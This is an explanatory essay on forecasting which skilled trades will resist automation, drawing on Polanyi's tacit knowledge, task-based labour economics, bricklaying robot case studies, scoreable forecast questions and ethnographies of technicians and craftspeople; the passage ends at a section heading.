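# Forecasting which skilled trades will resist automation, using research on tacit craft knowledge

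## Skilled trades, tacit knowledge and the case for slow automation

A skilled trade is a manual occupation, such as plumbing, masonry or welding, that people learn largely by practice under experienced workers. Apprentices usually get some classroom teaching in codes, drawings and safety, but they spend most of their several years of training on real jobs. Economists and AI researchers have predicted that machines will be slow to take over these occupations. They usually argue that tradespeople cannot put much of what they know into words, and that nobody can program a skill that no one can explain. This forecast seldom comes with a date, and the argument behind it has several steps that can fail separately.

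Studies of automation usually analyze tasks, such as soldering a joint, rather than whole occupations. The economists Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and distinguish it from a skill, which is something the worker has. For example, freeing a stuck pipe is a task that draws on a skill, the plumber's feel for threads.

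### A seized fitting

Suppose a plumber in an old house has to free a threaded steel elbow that has rusted onto a pipe running into a wall. The plumber shuts off the water, holds the pipe still with one wrench and pulls on the elbow with another, but it doesn't move. Penetrating oil might help. Heat might too, because it expands the fitting, but there is dry timber close enough to catch fire. A few taps with a hammer may crack the rust. On the next pull something gives slightly, and the plumber has to tell whether the thread is starting to turn or the pipe is starting to twist. If the pipe is twisting, it may damage a hidden joint inside the wall. At some point it makes more sense to cut the pipe and rebuild the run with new parts.

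A manual could list nearly all of those steps, but it is much more difficult to write down how hard to lean, or how a thread about to turn feels different from a pipe about to fail.

### What Polanyi meant

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people act on but do not, or cannot, put fully into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", a remark that most later writing on the subject quotes or paraphrases.

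Polanyi described the mechanism in an earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), which distinguishes knowing something by attending to it from knowing something by relying on it while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the road while relying on small muscular corrections, and can ride well with a wrong idea of those corrections or none at all. Similarly, a person feeling the way with a stick at first notices only the jerks against the hand, but with practice comes to sense the objects at the far end. The plumber likewise feels the thread, although the pressure is on the palm. The plumber cannot simply shift attention back to the palm because, on Polanyi's account, concentrating on the parts of a skill disrupts the whole.

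This is also why practice takes up so much of a trade's training. An instructor can name and demonstrate the movements, but pupils have to discover for themselves how to coordinate them, because the instructor cannot put that knack into words.

Polanyi allowed that tacit knowledge might be partly uncovered. He accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, though never completely, and that somebody may one day work out how people keep their balance on a bicycle. Knowledge is tacit relative to the person doing the work, so an observer with instruments might still be able to discover it. The term may also cover several kinds of knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes knowledge that people could tell but have not told, knowledge held in the body, and knowledge held by a social group.

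### From unstated rules to slow automation

The argument that economists built on Polanyi's remark goes roughly like this, with a last step added for the trades:

1. To make a computer do a task, a programmer must state the rules for doing it.
2. People do some tasks by skills whose rules nobody can state.
3. Programmers therefore cannot automate those tasks in the ordinary way, and machines come to them late.
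4. Skilled trades contain many tasks of this kind, so machines will come late to the trades.

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) modelled the labour market in terms of tasks. It called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them as code. The distinction does not depend on how dull a task is. Moving a windshield into place on an assembly line was classed as routine, while driving through city traffic was classed as nonroutine, even though most adults find it easy.

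Their model predicts that as computers get cheaper, firms will use them in place of people for routine tasks, and people will shift towards nonroutine mental work, which computers make more productive. To test this, they combined employment data for 1960 to 1998 with ratings from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a US Department of Labor reference work covering more than 12,000 detailed occupations. As predicted, industries that were heavy in routine tasks in 1960 adopted computers faster. On average, an industry with a routine share 10 percentage points higher stood about 19 points higher in the ranking of industries by computer use in 1997. Routine share explained only about a tenth of the variation between industries.

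O*NET, the US government database that describes occupations by their tasks and the abilities they need, succeeded that dictionary. Autor and colleagues thought it was potentially more up to date but unsuitable for tracking change over time.

The 2003 results are weak evidence about plumbers and masons. The model mostly sets nonroutine manual work aside, because Autor and colleagues expected computers neither to replace it nor to help much with it; their examples were truck driving and janitorial services. Their measures also fit the trades poorly. They used finger dexterity to measure routine manual work, such as packing eggs or attaching the hands to watches, and coordination of eye, hand and foot to measure nonroutine manual work, such as driving a bus or pruning trees. A plumber's finger dexterity would therefore raise the routine score. Neither rating depends on whether the workplace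 changes from job to job.

Which tasks count as "nonroutine" also changes over time, because it depends on what rules programmers can write. The driving example is already out of date, since self-driving cars and trucks are now on the road, as Narayanan (2026) observes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*.

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the difficulty of automating tasks that people can do but cannot explain, such as breaking an egg over a mixing bowl. He states the condition more strongly than Polanyi did, saying that engineers cannot program a process that neither they nor the scientific community explicitly understands. Many plumbers cannot explain their technique, but the constraint applies only if an engineer with a force sensor and a few hundred old fittings could not work out the technique either.

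Autor described two ways around the paradox. Engineers can control the environment so that the machine needs less flexibility, or they can use machine learning. He illustrated machine learning with the task of recognising chairs. A programmer who defines a chair by its legs, arms, seat and back will miss chairs that lack one of these, but a looser definition will include tables. A learning program instead infers from a large set of labelled pictures which features predict that an object is a chair. Its programmers do not supply the rules and cannot extract them from the program afterwards.

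That seriously weakens step 1. If a machine can learn from examples, tacit knowledge is not necessarily out of its reach, so the case for slow automation needs further support, such as a shortage of good examples or the serious consequences of mistakes. In 2014 Autor reported that researchers disagreed about how far machine learning would go. Some expected it to approach or exceed human ability as data and computing power grew. Others suspected that it would be right on average but miss many of the most important exceptions. Whether machines can handle exceptions is the main question for repair work, because a repair plumber spends much of the day dealing with them.

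Autor expected plumbers, builders and electricians to persist in the coming decades, but he did not derive this from the paradox alone. He conjectured that such jobs combine routine technical tasks with adaptability, problem-solving and dealing with people, and that dividing them between a machine and a worker would make the service worse. On this view, a job can persist even if much of the work in it is automated. Cranes, excavators and nail guns do so much construction work that firms need far fewer workers for a given project than they did fifty years earlier, but a site still produces nothing without workers.

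### Moravec's paradox

Robotics researchers had separately reached a similar expectation. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines have had more trouble with perception and movement, which people find easy, than with formal reasoning, which people find difficult. In *The Universal Robot*, a paper from the early 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec described the first attempts at MIT and Stanford to attach cameras and arms to computers. Reasoning programs by then performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks from a table, and often failed. Twenty years later, computers at his own university played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot to find and move the pieces would still have been complex and unreliable.

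His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not especially good at it.

Autor treats Moravec's paradox as the same phenomenon as Polanyi's paradox. He prefers Polanyi's name because it also explains why logic and arithmetic were easy to automate. People developed them as explicit tools, so the rules were already written down. A forecaster still has reason to separate the two, because Polanyi's paradox concerns what people can say, while Moravec's concerns what is hard to compute or build. Moravec called the retina the best understood major circuit in the human nervous system, yet he estimated that matching its output would take a billion computations a second, the full power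 of a leading supercomputer of the time. Chair recognition had the opposite problem. Nobody had adequate rules for it, yet, as Narayanan recounts, object recognition improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013, once researchers ran learning methods largely worked out in the 1980s on graphics processors.

The two obstacles need different solutions. Recordings of skilled people at work might make up for rules that nobody can state, but they would not help a robot whose gripper cannot feel a thread bind.

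Moravec expected the gap to close, with computer hardware matching even the best-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years. On raw processing power, that looks about right. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 arithmetic operations a second, similar to a single H100, a processor used to train and run AI models. Because the gap remains despite this similar speed, Erdil infers that the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks. He expects its advantage to be largest where a skill is both old and valuable for survival and reproduction. Age alone is not enough, since basic communication is old too and computers exchange data far faster than people can talk. From this Erdil makes a forecast, which he calls speculative and which gives no dates, that the abstract parts of mathematics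 and research, along with software engineering, will be automated early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later.

The evolutionary account is difficult to apply to a trade. Natural selection shaped gripping, balancing and seeing, which plumbers share with everyone else, but not skills specific to plumbing, such as working with pipe threads. The account may well explain why a robot has trouble getting a wrench onto a pipe elbow under the floor, but it does not obviously cover the judgment that an apprentice picks up in a few years. For that judgment, the case for slow automation has to rest on Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge.

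Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox as a forecasting tool. He argues that nobody has tested it and that the pattern may come from the choice of tasks. Researchers take little interest in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or in those that defeat both, such as predicting stock prices. Once these are excluded, the remaining tasks will show an inverse relation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines, even if no such relation holds across all tasks. He adds that the paradox gives false comfort about robotics, where a breakthrough could come as abruptly as it did in computer vision. The objection about selection seems right, and it means the paradox can't be used to predict when tasks will be automated, or even to rank them reliably. But it does not show that any particular manual task is easy for a robot. Judging whether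 a robot can free a seized pipe elbow requires examining robots and the task itself.

### Three features to test

"Tacit" is too broad a term for forecasting, since it covers riding a bicycle, recognising a face and knowing when a thread will turn. The seized fitting suggests three narrower features of the work that might each slow automation.

An **irregular environment** is a workplace that nobody has arranged for a machine and whose layout, materials or condition differ from job to job. Autor contrasts the robot that installs windshields in a car factory with the technician who replaces a broken one. The technician has to remove the old glass and prepare the frame in whatever state it is in. Moravec had already explained the economics in *Robots That Rove* (1984). An arm on an assembly line repeatedly meets nearly identical conditions, so a cheap specialised method beats an expensive general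 one. A mobile robot regularly meets unexpected conditions, and special grippers are no longer worth their cost when it must handle many unexpected objects.

**Improvisation** means changing the method, tool or part during the job because the planned one does not fit, as when the plumber gives up on the elbow and cuts the pipe. Machines have long been able to do this in a limited way. Shakey, a mobile robot built at the research institute SRI around 1970, had planning software that could revise a plan when something went wrong. But its surroundings, as Moravec describes them, contained only clean walls and a few large smooth blocks, and its vision program took about an hour to find a block and a ramp.

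**Embodied judgment** is deciding by touch, sound, resistance or look while working with the hands. Polanyi's closest example is medical percussion, in which a doctor taps a patient's body and interprets the feel and the sound together. A plumber does something similar when tapping a rusted joint.

These features can occur separately. A welder at a factory bench may join identical parts all day and still guide each weld by the look of the molten metal. A technician who replaces water meters works in a different cellar at every address but mostly repeats one procedure. Repair plumbing, a common example, combines all of the features. The scarcity of robot plumbers therefore cannot by itself show which feature is responsible, or whether the main obstacle is something more ordinary, such as the cost of bringing a machine across town for a twenty-minute job.

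## Stating a forecast that can be scored

"Bricklaying will resist automation" sounds like a forecast, but nobody could settle a bet on it. In 2026 one side could point to robots laying the walls of Dutch houses, the other to the masons who still build nearly all the rest, and neither would have to concede. Before the claim can turn out right or wrong, a forecaster has to fix four things:

- the unit, which may be a task (placing bricks in a straight wall), a whole trade (everything masons do) or a setting (new houses, old chimneys)
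- the event that would count as automation
- the place
- the date

Even well-known forecasts lack some of the details needed to score them. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne set no specific date in their 2013 estimates of which American occupations computers could take over.

The event causes the most confusion, because people use "automated" for at least five different ones. They usually happen in this order:

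1. Shown in a laboratory: a machine does the task under conditions that its builders chose.
2. Used on a paid job: a customer pays for work that the machine did.
3. Cheaper than a worker: the machine's work costs less than a person's of the same quality, counting the people who load, move and repair it.
4. Doing half the work: machines do at least half of the task in the chosen place.
5. Employment falling: fewer people work in the trade than before.

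The order does not always hold. A company may sell a machine's work at a loss for years, and employment may fall in a trade where no machine does the work.

### Bricklaying, one event at a time

Masons set thousands of nearly identical objects in nearly identical ways, so their work looks easy to automate. Potter (2021), in *Where are the robotic bricklayers*, found patents for mechanical bricklayers from 1899, 1904 and 1924. These machines were designed to run along the top of the wall, spread mortar and set down bricks at regular intervals, but they could not sense where the bricks had landed.

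In May 1967 British cinemas showed a newsreel of a similar machine on rails, the Motor Mason. The narrator said that it laid bricks five to ten times faster than the ordinary method and needed only one bricklayer and two unskilled men, according to the script in Construction Manager's *Motor Mason, the 1960s bricklaying ‘robot’, discovered in British Pathé archive*. A Construction Manager reader who had entered the industry in 1964 remembered trouble with corners, upright joints and the amount of mortar that different bricks needed. Machines had therefore laid bricks in a demonstration by 1967 at the latest, but the date may be much later if the demonstration has to include a corner. Researchers tried again in the late 1980s and 1990s with sensors and robotic arms, but Potter found that most got no further than a technical description.

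Paid use is also hard to date. *Robot Bricklayers*, a 1947 item in New Zealand's Lake County Mail, reports that builders used an "electric bricklayer" on a large Glasgow housing scheme in the 1920s. The item is weak evidence because it also credits a new American machine with laying 100,000 bricks in an eight-hour day, which seems implausible.

A better-documented date is 2015, when SAM, the Semi-Automated Mason from the American company Construction Robotics, started work on commercial projects. SAM is a robot arm on a movable scaffold that spreads mortar on each brick and places it according to a digital map of the wall. The Mason Contractors Association of America's *Lay it again, SAM* (2015) gave its speed as 230 bricks an hour, compared with 300 to 500 a day, or about 40 to 60 an hour, for a typical mason. ForConstructionPros, a trade publication, later put the original version at 150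 bricks an hour and an improved one at 350.

SAM's 350 bricks an hour is six to nine times the rate of one typical mason. But SAM needed a mason to operate it, a labourer to load it and a second mason to fasten wall ties and clean up behind it. ForConstructionPros put the gain over a pair of masons at two to three times. Potter adds that SAM could not turn corners or finish joints, and had trouble outpacing people on short walls.

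SAM did get substantial work. BD+C, another trade publication, reported that the robots were used at a $52 million naval barracks in Illinois and could lay a brick every seven to ten seconds. By 2021, though, SAM's maker was featuring MULE more prominently. MULE is an arm that takes the weight of a block while the mason guides it into place. Fortune (2019) reported that the bricklayers' union had welcomed MULE more warmly than it had SAM.

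The Australian company FBR built Hadrian X, a truck with a long boom that carries blocks to the wall and sets them in adhesive instead of mortar. Demaitre (2015), in *Robotic bricklayers gear up for construction demand*, reported the company's claim of 1,000 bricks an hour for the prototype. Hadrian X averaged 174 blocks an hour on its first commercial building, in Western Australia, according to The Market Online. FBR later announced 330 an hour for a newer model on a structure of 751 blocks, a little over two hours' work at that rate.

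FBR's latest model exceeded 285 blocks an hour in factory tests in October 2025, according to the company's *Appendix 4E & Unaudited Preliminary Financial Report* (2026). FBR also reported a record of about 36 square metres of wall an hour with large-format blocks, an area that would take roughly 1,800 to 2,200 ordinary bricks. FBR has therefore reached 1,000 bricks an hour if the question counts wall area, but it is less than a third of the way there if the question counts objects placed.

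Faster machines did not bring FBR much paid work. By 2021 Hadrian had built the walls of three or four buildings in Australia. FBR's *Appendix 4D Half year report* (2026) shows revenue of A$551,558 for the year to June 2026, of which A$528,661 came from selling trucks. A machine can therefore pass the test of first paid use without being in regular paid use five years later.

European companies have gone further. Mereu (2026), in *How Monumental taught robots to think like masons*, reports that Monumental, an Amsterdam startup, has more than 150 robots and has built over 100 homes in the Netherlands and Britain. InternetUA's *У Франції розробили робота-муляра, здатного звести 60 квадратних метрів стіни за день* (2026) reports that another robot, WLTR, has laid more than 55,000 square metres of masonry since its first prototype in 2021, and that 12 are now at work in several European countries.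 In France, however, WLTR was still on a test site in November 2026, so whether it is in paid use depends on the country. PORR, an Austrian contractor, uses what appears to be the same model. Kireççi (2026), in *Dev robotun inşaat marifeti görenleri şaşırttı*, gives its speed as up to 10 square metres an hour.

WLTR's top speed is 60 square metres a day. At that rate, its output since 2021 would take about 920 days of work, or 76 days for each of the twelve machines. Unless most of the fleet is very new, the machines have been slow or idle much of the time.

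Outsiders can't easily tell whether any of these machines is cheaper than a mason, because the companies publish speeds and occasionally prices, but not full costs. Monumental sells finished walls rather than robots, and at first it hired masons at its own expense to build the corners.

Robots are much further from doing half of all bricklaying. Builders in Britain and the Netherlands finish well over a hundred thousand homes a year, and Monumental has built little more than a hundred in total. In *What bricklaying has taught Monumental about robots in construction* (Wessling, 2026), its chief executive, Salar al Khafaji, says that construction robotics is generally at the stage of small pilots. A 2010 forecast that bricklaying would resist automation until 2025 was wrong if automation meant robots working on paid jobs, but right if it meant robots doing half of the work.

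### Capability lag and adoption lag

Two lags help to separate the causes of delay. Capability lag is how much later machines can first do a task than they can do comparable tasks. Adoption lag is the number of years from a machine's first paid use on a task to machines doing half of that task. The time between the first demonstration and the first paid use belongs to neither. For bricklaying with sensors and robotic arms, it took roughly 25 years to get from the first research projects to SAM. A forecast for half the work is therefore a sum:

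*date of half the work = date machines could do comparable tasks + capability lag + years from demonstration to paid use + adoption lag*

The last term is still unknown for bricklaying. It is at least eleven years if counted from SAM and about a century if counted from the Glasgow machine.

Some features of the work lengthen only one of the lags. Mortar, for example, lengthened the capability lag because it behaves partly like a liquid and partly like a solid, and varies from batch to batch. Potter found that researchers of the 1980s and 1990s often designed mortarless walls to avoid it, and that one of them wrote in 1996 that handling it was too difficult. Monumental's engineers eventually built a nozzle that adjusts its vibration and flow as it works. They can fit the same nozzle to every robot, so mortar need not slow adoption much.

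Short walls, by contrast, can slow adoption without adding to the capability lag, because a robot that can lay a long wall can lay a short one. The crew has to set up the machine either way, and a short wall has fewer bricks over which to recover that time. If a region's houses have mostly short walls, adoption there may be slow however good the robot is. Contractors' reluctance to risk a new method, which Potter also describes, likewise slows adoption without adding to the capability lag.

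A missing ability may not delay a robot's paid use if people can do that part of the work. Monumental's robots started on paid jobs before they could build corners, and they still stop for a mason to install the lintel, the beam over a door or window.

An irregular environment can lengthen both lags. A few weeks before an early job, Monumental's staff learned that the bricks would be pitch black. They had trained their vision software on red and lighter bricks, and it could not recognise black ones, so they had to collect new data and retrain it. Such surprises make the first working robot harder to build, and they recur as a company moves into new regions. They should become rarer as the company collects more data, which is why al Khafaji takes varied jobs early.

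### New walls and old ones

All of these machines build new walls. Masons also replace cracked bricks, scrape out and refill crumbling joints, and take down and rebuild chimneys. SAM needs a map of every brick it will set, and Monumental's software works from architects' drawings. Somebody would have to make the map first for an old chimney that leans, and part of the job is deciding which bricks can stay. A forecast for "bricklaying" that doesn't separate new construction from repair will mostly reflect whichever one the forecaster had in mind.

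The choice of measure can also hide the difference, so a question about half the work has to specify whether that means half the hours, half the bricks or half of something else. Suppose the masons in a town spend 60 of every 100 working hours on new walls and 40 on repair, but repair uses only 5 of every 100 bricks. If robots laid every brick in the new walls, they would do 95 percent of the work measured by bricks but less than 60 percent measured by hours, because people would still do all of the repair and the lintels and ties in the new walls.

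### Why employment cannot settle it alone

Employment figures are an imperfect way to score a forecast about automation because the number of masons, for example, depends on much besides machines, though governments already publish these figures and jobs are what most people care about.

Employment in a trade also depends on demand. The Motor Mason's narrator predicted that more bricklayers would be needed, because cheaper brickwork would win back customers from concrete. That is possible. If a machine halves the labour in a wall and builders put up twice as many walls, employment stays the same. But Potter notes that masonry has lost importance in rich countries over the years, which would reduce the need for masons even without robots.

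Building cycles can change employment figures faster than robots can. In Britain, project starts in the three months to September 2025 were 15 percent below those of the previous three months (Wilén 2025, *Construction Review*). In the three months to July 2026, starts fell by another 7 percent even as main contract awards rose by 17 percent (Wilén 2026, *Construction Review*). A forecaster who counted masons at the bottom of a slump could easily blame robots for job losses caused by a lack of orders.

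Immigration changes the supply of masons, so a new visa rule could raise or lower employment while the robots' share of the work stayed the same. That share can also grow for years before any mason loses a job, if robots take work that nobody was available to do. Al Khafaji told Wessling that bricklaying is the top shortage occupation in several European countries, including Britain, the Netherlands and Germany. Employment is still worth forecasting for its own sake, but a forecaster who uses it as evidence about automation also needs figures for the amount of work and the machines' share of it.

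### Two questions that can be settled

A well-formed question specifies the unit, event, place and date, and the source that will settle the answer. It also specifies how to treat borderline cases or a missing source. The forecaster then gives a probability. Under the Brier score, a common scoring rule, the penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event does not happen, the penalty is 0.64 for a forecast of 80 percent and 0.04 for a forecast of 20 percent.

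The first question concerns paid use by one company:

> By 31 August 2028, will FBR have reported to the Australian Securities Exchange that Hadrian machines have built at least 5,400 square metres of wall in Victoria for its customer AMOVEO?

FBR (2026) announced a binding 24-month contract for that amount, worth A$400,000 to A$450,000, in its report on the March 2026 quarter. FBR's stock-exchange filings would settle the question. If they give no area, A$400,000 of revenue from the contract counts as a yes. If FBR has stopped filing without reporting either figure, the answer is no. At the speed of the factory tests, the whole contract is about 150 hours of laying. But FBR had only A$27,814 in cash at the end of June 2026, and it expected its auditors to report material uncertainty about whether it could stay in business. The probability should therefore depend more on FBR's finances than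 on how fast Hadrian lays blocks.

The second question concerns half the work:

> Will robots have laid most of the outer-wall bricks in at least half of the new brick-faced houses completed in the Netherlands in 2035?

A survey would settle this question. Researchers would draw 200 such houses at random from the national buildings register, which records the year of construction, and ask each main contractor who or what laid the bricks. A robot counts if it placed the bricks without a person guiding its arm, even if people loaded it and built the corners. Repairs do not count. With 200 houses the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the question should specify that the survey's figure decides the outcome. If nobody has completed the survey by the end of 2036, the question is void. It would help to find someone to pay for the survey beforehand, since ordinary building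 statistics do not record whether a person or a robot laid the bricks.

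## Using ethnographies to find what a trade knows

To assign a probability to a well-formed question, a forecaster has to know in some detail what the workers do. Official descriptions of an occupation mostly list its tasks. An entry such as "repair leaking pipes" covers both a ten-minute job under a kitchen sink and work on a seized fitting beside dry timber. It omits how often each comes up, what the plumber notices while working, and what happens when the first attempt fails.

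Ethnographers of work collect this kind of detail. Most are anthropologists or sociologists who spend months or years with a group of workers and take notes on what they do and what they say about it. Many learn the job themselves. In *Toward an Anthropology of Mathematizing*, Marchand (2018) recounts two decades of fieldwork, first as a labourer and apprentice with masons in Yemen and Mali, then as a woodwork trainee in East London. He noticed early on that builders often taught skills and coordinated work with little or no speech, so he paid closer attention to how they moved. The London fieldwork took two years and earned him a diploma in fine woodwork, according to SOAS's *Department of Anthropology and Sociology* web page.

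Close observation also turns up work that people don't usually associate with a trade. Tummons's *I've got a mountain of paperwork to do!* describes the reading and writing that bicycle mechanics do in a workshop in the north of England. A forecaster should also count the time spent on this work, because software could take over the forms long before a robot can true a wheel.

### Photocopier technicians

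The most useful study for a forecaster is Julian Orr's study of the technicians who serviced Xerox's photocopiers. Xerox hired Orr in 1979 to look after experimental equipment at PARC, its research centre in California, and by 1984 he was studying the technicians. He had learned his technical skills in the military, and he took Xerox's three-week course on the 1075 copier before going out on calls. Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* retells the study with long quotations from Orr's 1996 book.

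Copiers of the same model behaved differently. Xerox had designed the 1075 for fewer than 40,000 copies a month, but some offices put six or seven times as many through it, which caused faults the designers had not foreseen. Users caused about half of the problems, for example by loading paper with the curl facing the wrong way. So the environment was irregular, even though the machines were factory-made and stood in ordinary offices.

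The technicians used whatever evidence they could find. Orr watched one begin a call by going through the copies in the wastebasket and work out from them that the customer had reported the wrong fault. Technicians also taught customers to recognise the noises of each stage of copying, so that the customers could describe a breakdown usefully. For difficult faults they often called in a colleague, because a second person might interpret the same facts differently. Over meals they told each other stories about strange faults, and news of a fault spread mainly through these stories.

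Xerox's manuals were much less help. They led the technician through a decision tree without explaining the purpose of each test, and the design engineers who wrote them did not consult the technicians. *Semantics of Procedures* (Moran, Russell and colleagues, 1988) describes a US Army project to improve on such manuals, by a team that included Orr. The team put the procedures on a computer and tried to add the reasons for each step, but found that the reasons were hard to add once the procedures were written, and that the format still could not easily allow for unpredictable troubleshooting. They also concluded that a technician needs only an adequate grasp of how one component affects another, not an understanding of the whole machine. If that is also true of a diagnostic program, its designers have less knowledge to capture than the technicians' expertise might suggest.

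In 1991, after several years of work, researchers at PARC showed technicians an expert system they had built, a program meant to reproduce specialists' reasoning. The technicians called it ingenious but of little use, because it covered only common faults that they all knew how to fix. The researchers then built Eureka, a database of tips that technicians wrote and checked themselves. One tip was to load a certain coated paper curl side down, the opposite of what technicians had learned in the training course.

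In the first trial, in France, 40 technicians used Eureka while 40 similar technicians worked without it. After two months, the Eureka group's parts costs and service times were both about 10 percent lower. The groups were small, and the researchers matched them instead of assigning people at random, so some of the difference may come from who was in each group. Xerox eventually extended Eureka to all 25,000 of its technicians.

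Much of what the technicians knew could therefore have been written down but hadn't been, which makes it the first of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge. Some technicians even had a reason to hide it, because managers equated good service with following the manual. One kept an unmarked copy to show inspectors and a separate sheet of tips for doing the job. Much of this knowledge was written down within about ten years of Orr's early work, so it would have been wrong to conclude from that work that the knowledge could only be passed on in conversation. But Brand notes that Eureka lost most of what the teams knew about handling customers, perhaps because each team had different customers.

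### Iron, wood and salvaged parts

Orr's technicians spent much of their time working out what was wrong. In other crafts, more of the difficulty lies in shaping the material. Charles Keller was a professor of anthropology and a practising blacksmith. In their chapter *Thinking and acting with iron* (1993), he and Janet Keller examine what a smith needs to know to make one particular object. They argue that smiths revise their plan as they see what is happening in the iron, and that the new plan changes what they do next.

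In *tools and making*, a commentary on a later article by the Kellers, Lemke (1999) points to their photograph of a smithy with its tools in full view. Seeing the tools reminds the smith of what to try next, so the smith can rely partly on the workshop's layout instead of memory. A repair plumber, by contrast, has to work with whatever is in the van.

The Kellers held that language plays no essential part in smithing, which relies on images and physical skill. Lemke doubted this, because smiths use language to learn the craft and may talk or hum to pace themselves as they work. He also thought that still images explain little, and that smiths are guided by an imagined movement that they feel as well as see. If so, pictures of each stage of the work would be poor training material for a robot, and recordings of motion and force would be better.

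The Kellers describe knowledge and practice as two things that affect each other. Raven (2013), in *Artisanal Knowledge*, makes the more basic criticism that a skill is both at once, with no separate body of statements behind it. On that view, an engineer could not automate smithing by interviewing smiths.

The closest description of fine handwork is in *Knowledge in Hand* (Marchand 2012), which takes the example of a right-handed carpenter clearing waste wood from a housing joint, a slot cut across one board to hold the end of another. Her right hand drives the chisel. Her left hand holds the blade lightly between thumb and fingertips, and slides up and down it to balance force against accuracy. She lines up the edge by sight and feel, adjusts to the sound of the blade and the character of the timber, and runs her fingers along the slot to check its depth. This is a typical case rather than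 a record of a single observed session. Marchand reports the neurologist Frank Wilson's view that the right hand's repetitive motion needs little monitoring, while the left continually anticipates and adapts. The left hand may therefore be harder for a robot to replace, a difficulty that the task name "chiselling" does not show.

Marchand also joined a building team in Djenné, a town of mud-brick houses in Mali. *The Masons of Djenne*, Massing's review of the resulting book, reports that the masons used no paper plans and explained distances to apprentices by drawing in the sand. They set window heights by the body, for example at the owner's eye level, rather than by a standard measurement. To space the ornaments along the top of a façade, a master started from an imagined centre line and moved wooden pegs until the arrangement looked right, so he could correct mistakes before building anything.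 Apprentices sometimes practised on a real wall by taking over the bricklaying when a master left to pray or run an errand.

Improvisation is most prominent in the work of a mechanic whom the sociologist Douglas Harper calls Willie, a jack-of-all-trades in northern New York. Harper wrote *Working Knowledge* (1987) after knowing him for years, an acquaintance that began with Harper's ageing Saab. He describes Willie mending cars and farm equipment, rebuilding machines and making new ones from salvaged material. A task list would probably include "replace worn part", which assumes the part is for sale. Willie also had to know what a piece of scrap was made of and what else it could be used for.

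### Building sites

*Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, which the MIT economist Piore first wrote for a 2019 conference, summarises two groups of studies. In Philadelphia, Natasha Iskander and Nichola Lowe studied immigrant construction workers whose employers gave them jobs without knowing how to do them. The workers adapted techniques from Mexico to the tools and materials they could find. They also watched experienced American workers from a distance, without being noticed, and used what they already knew to make sense of what they saw.

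Iskander later studied Asian migrants in Qatar, who were putting up monumental buildings with untested designs. The crews had no common language and worked at great heights on scaffolding that barely protected them. They kept each other from falling by physically supporting one another and moving together.

A robot could not easily replace one person in such a crew. But the crew needed this skill partly because the scaffolding was bad, and a contractor with better scaffolding would need less of that skill. Similarly, a competent foreman with proper instructions could have spared the Philadelphia workers some of the guessing. An ethnographer can show that workers have a skill and depend on it, but a forecaster also has to ask each time whether the building could go up without that skill.

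### Coding an episode

To use such accounts in a forecast, a reader has to turn them into something countable. A simple procedure has four steps:

1. Pick one job in one setting, such as repairing copiers in customers' offices.
2. List its episodes. An episode starts when the worker meets a problem and ends when the worker solves it or gives up. Break each episode into steps and keep them in order.
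3. For each step, mark what the worker sensed, what went wrong, who or what helped, and whether the worker could have undone the step.
4. Ask a second person to code the same text independently. Where the two disagree because the text leaves something out, write "unknown" instead of guessing.

The marks correspond to different obstacles for a machine. What the worker sensed indicates which sensors a robot would need and where the work depends on embodied judgment. What went wrong shows how irregular the work is, and what the worker did next shows whether they improvised. If others helped, the job may not be one person's work. Whether a step can be reversed affects how reliable a machine has to be, because it can retry a reversible step but may get only one attempt at an irreversible one.

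Brand quotes one of Orr's stories in full, and it is detailed enough to code. In it, a senior technician tells colleagues about a 1075 copier with a short circuit in one of its four dicorotrons, the components that control the electrical fields used in copying. Such a short used to burn out the circuit board, but Xerox had recently fitted a new board that survived it. The copier instead shut down with a misleading error code, and the technician and a colleague named Weber spent four hours finding the cause.

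| Step | What they sensed | What went wrong | Who or what helped | Could they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the copier | It ran about two cycles, stopped and displayed code E053 | The manual's entry for E053 left out the dicorotrons | Unknown | Yes |
| Search for the cause | Unknown | The fault persisted | Weber | Probably, apart from the lost time |
| Keep running the copier until it fails | A second code, F066, appeared with E053 | F066 appeared only occasionally | Weber | Yes, because the new board survived the short |
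| Check the dicorotrons | One was dead | Nothing | The manual's entry for F066 | Yes |
| Fit a new dicorotron | The copier ran normally | Nothing | Unknown | Yes |

The table shows an irregular fault and some improvisation, but hardly any embodied judgment. Two error codes were the decisive evidence. The manual's entry for F066 pointed to the dicorotrons, but F066 appeared only occasionally. A program trained on the repair records of a few thousand copiers might well have learned to suspect a dicorotron from E053 alone, although the manual's entry for that code did not mention one.

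The technicians could also let the copier fail repeatedly because the new board made that safe. With the old board, the same experiment might have destroyed an expensive part. Whether a step can be undone depends on the equipment as well as the worker, so a manufacturer can change which steps are reversible.

Marchand's carpenter would score nearly the opposite. She relies on sight, touch and sound throughout, nothing goes wrong, nobody helps her, and she cannot put back wood she has pared away. Both jobs involve tacit knowledge in the loose sense, but a machine that could do one might be unable to do the other.

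A set of coded episodes is only as representative as its source. Technicians told stories about strange faults and never about routine ones, so a forecaster who coded only stories would conclude that every call was difficult. If a team makes 45 one-hour routine calls and 5 four-hour difficult calls in a week, the difficult calls make up 10 percent of the calls and 31 percent of the hours, but all of the stories would be about them. Estimating a share of the work therefore requires records of ordinary days as well.

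### Piore's objection to counting tasks

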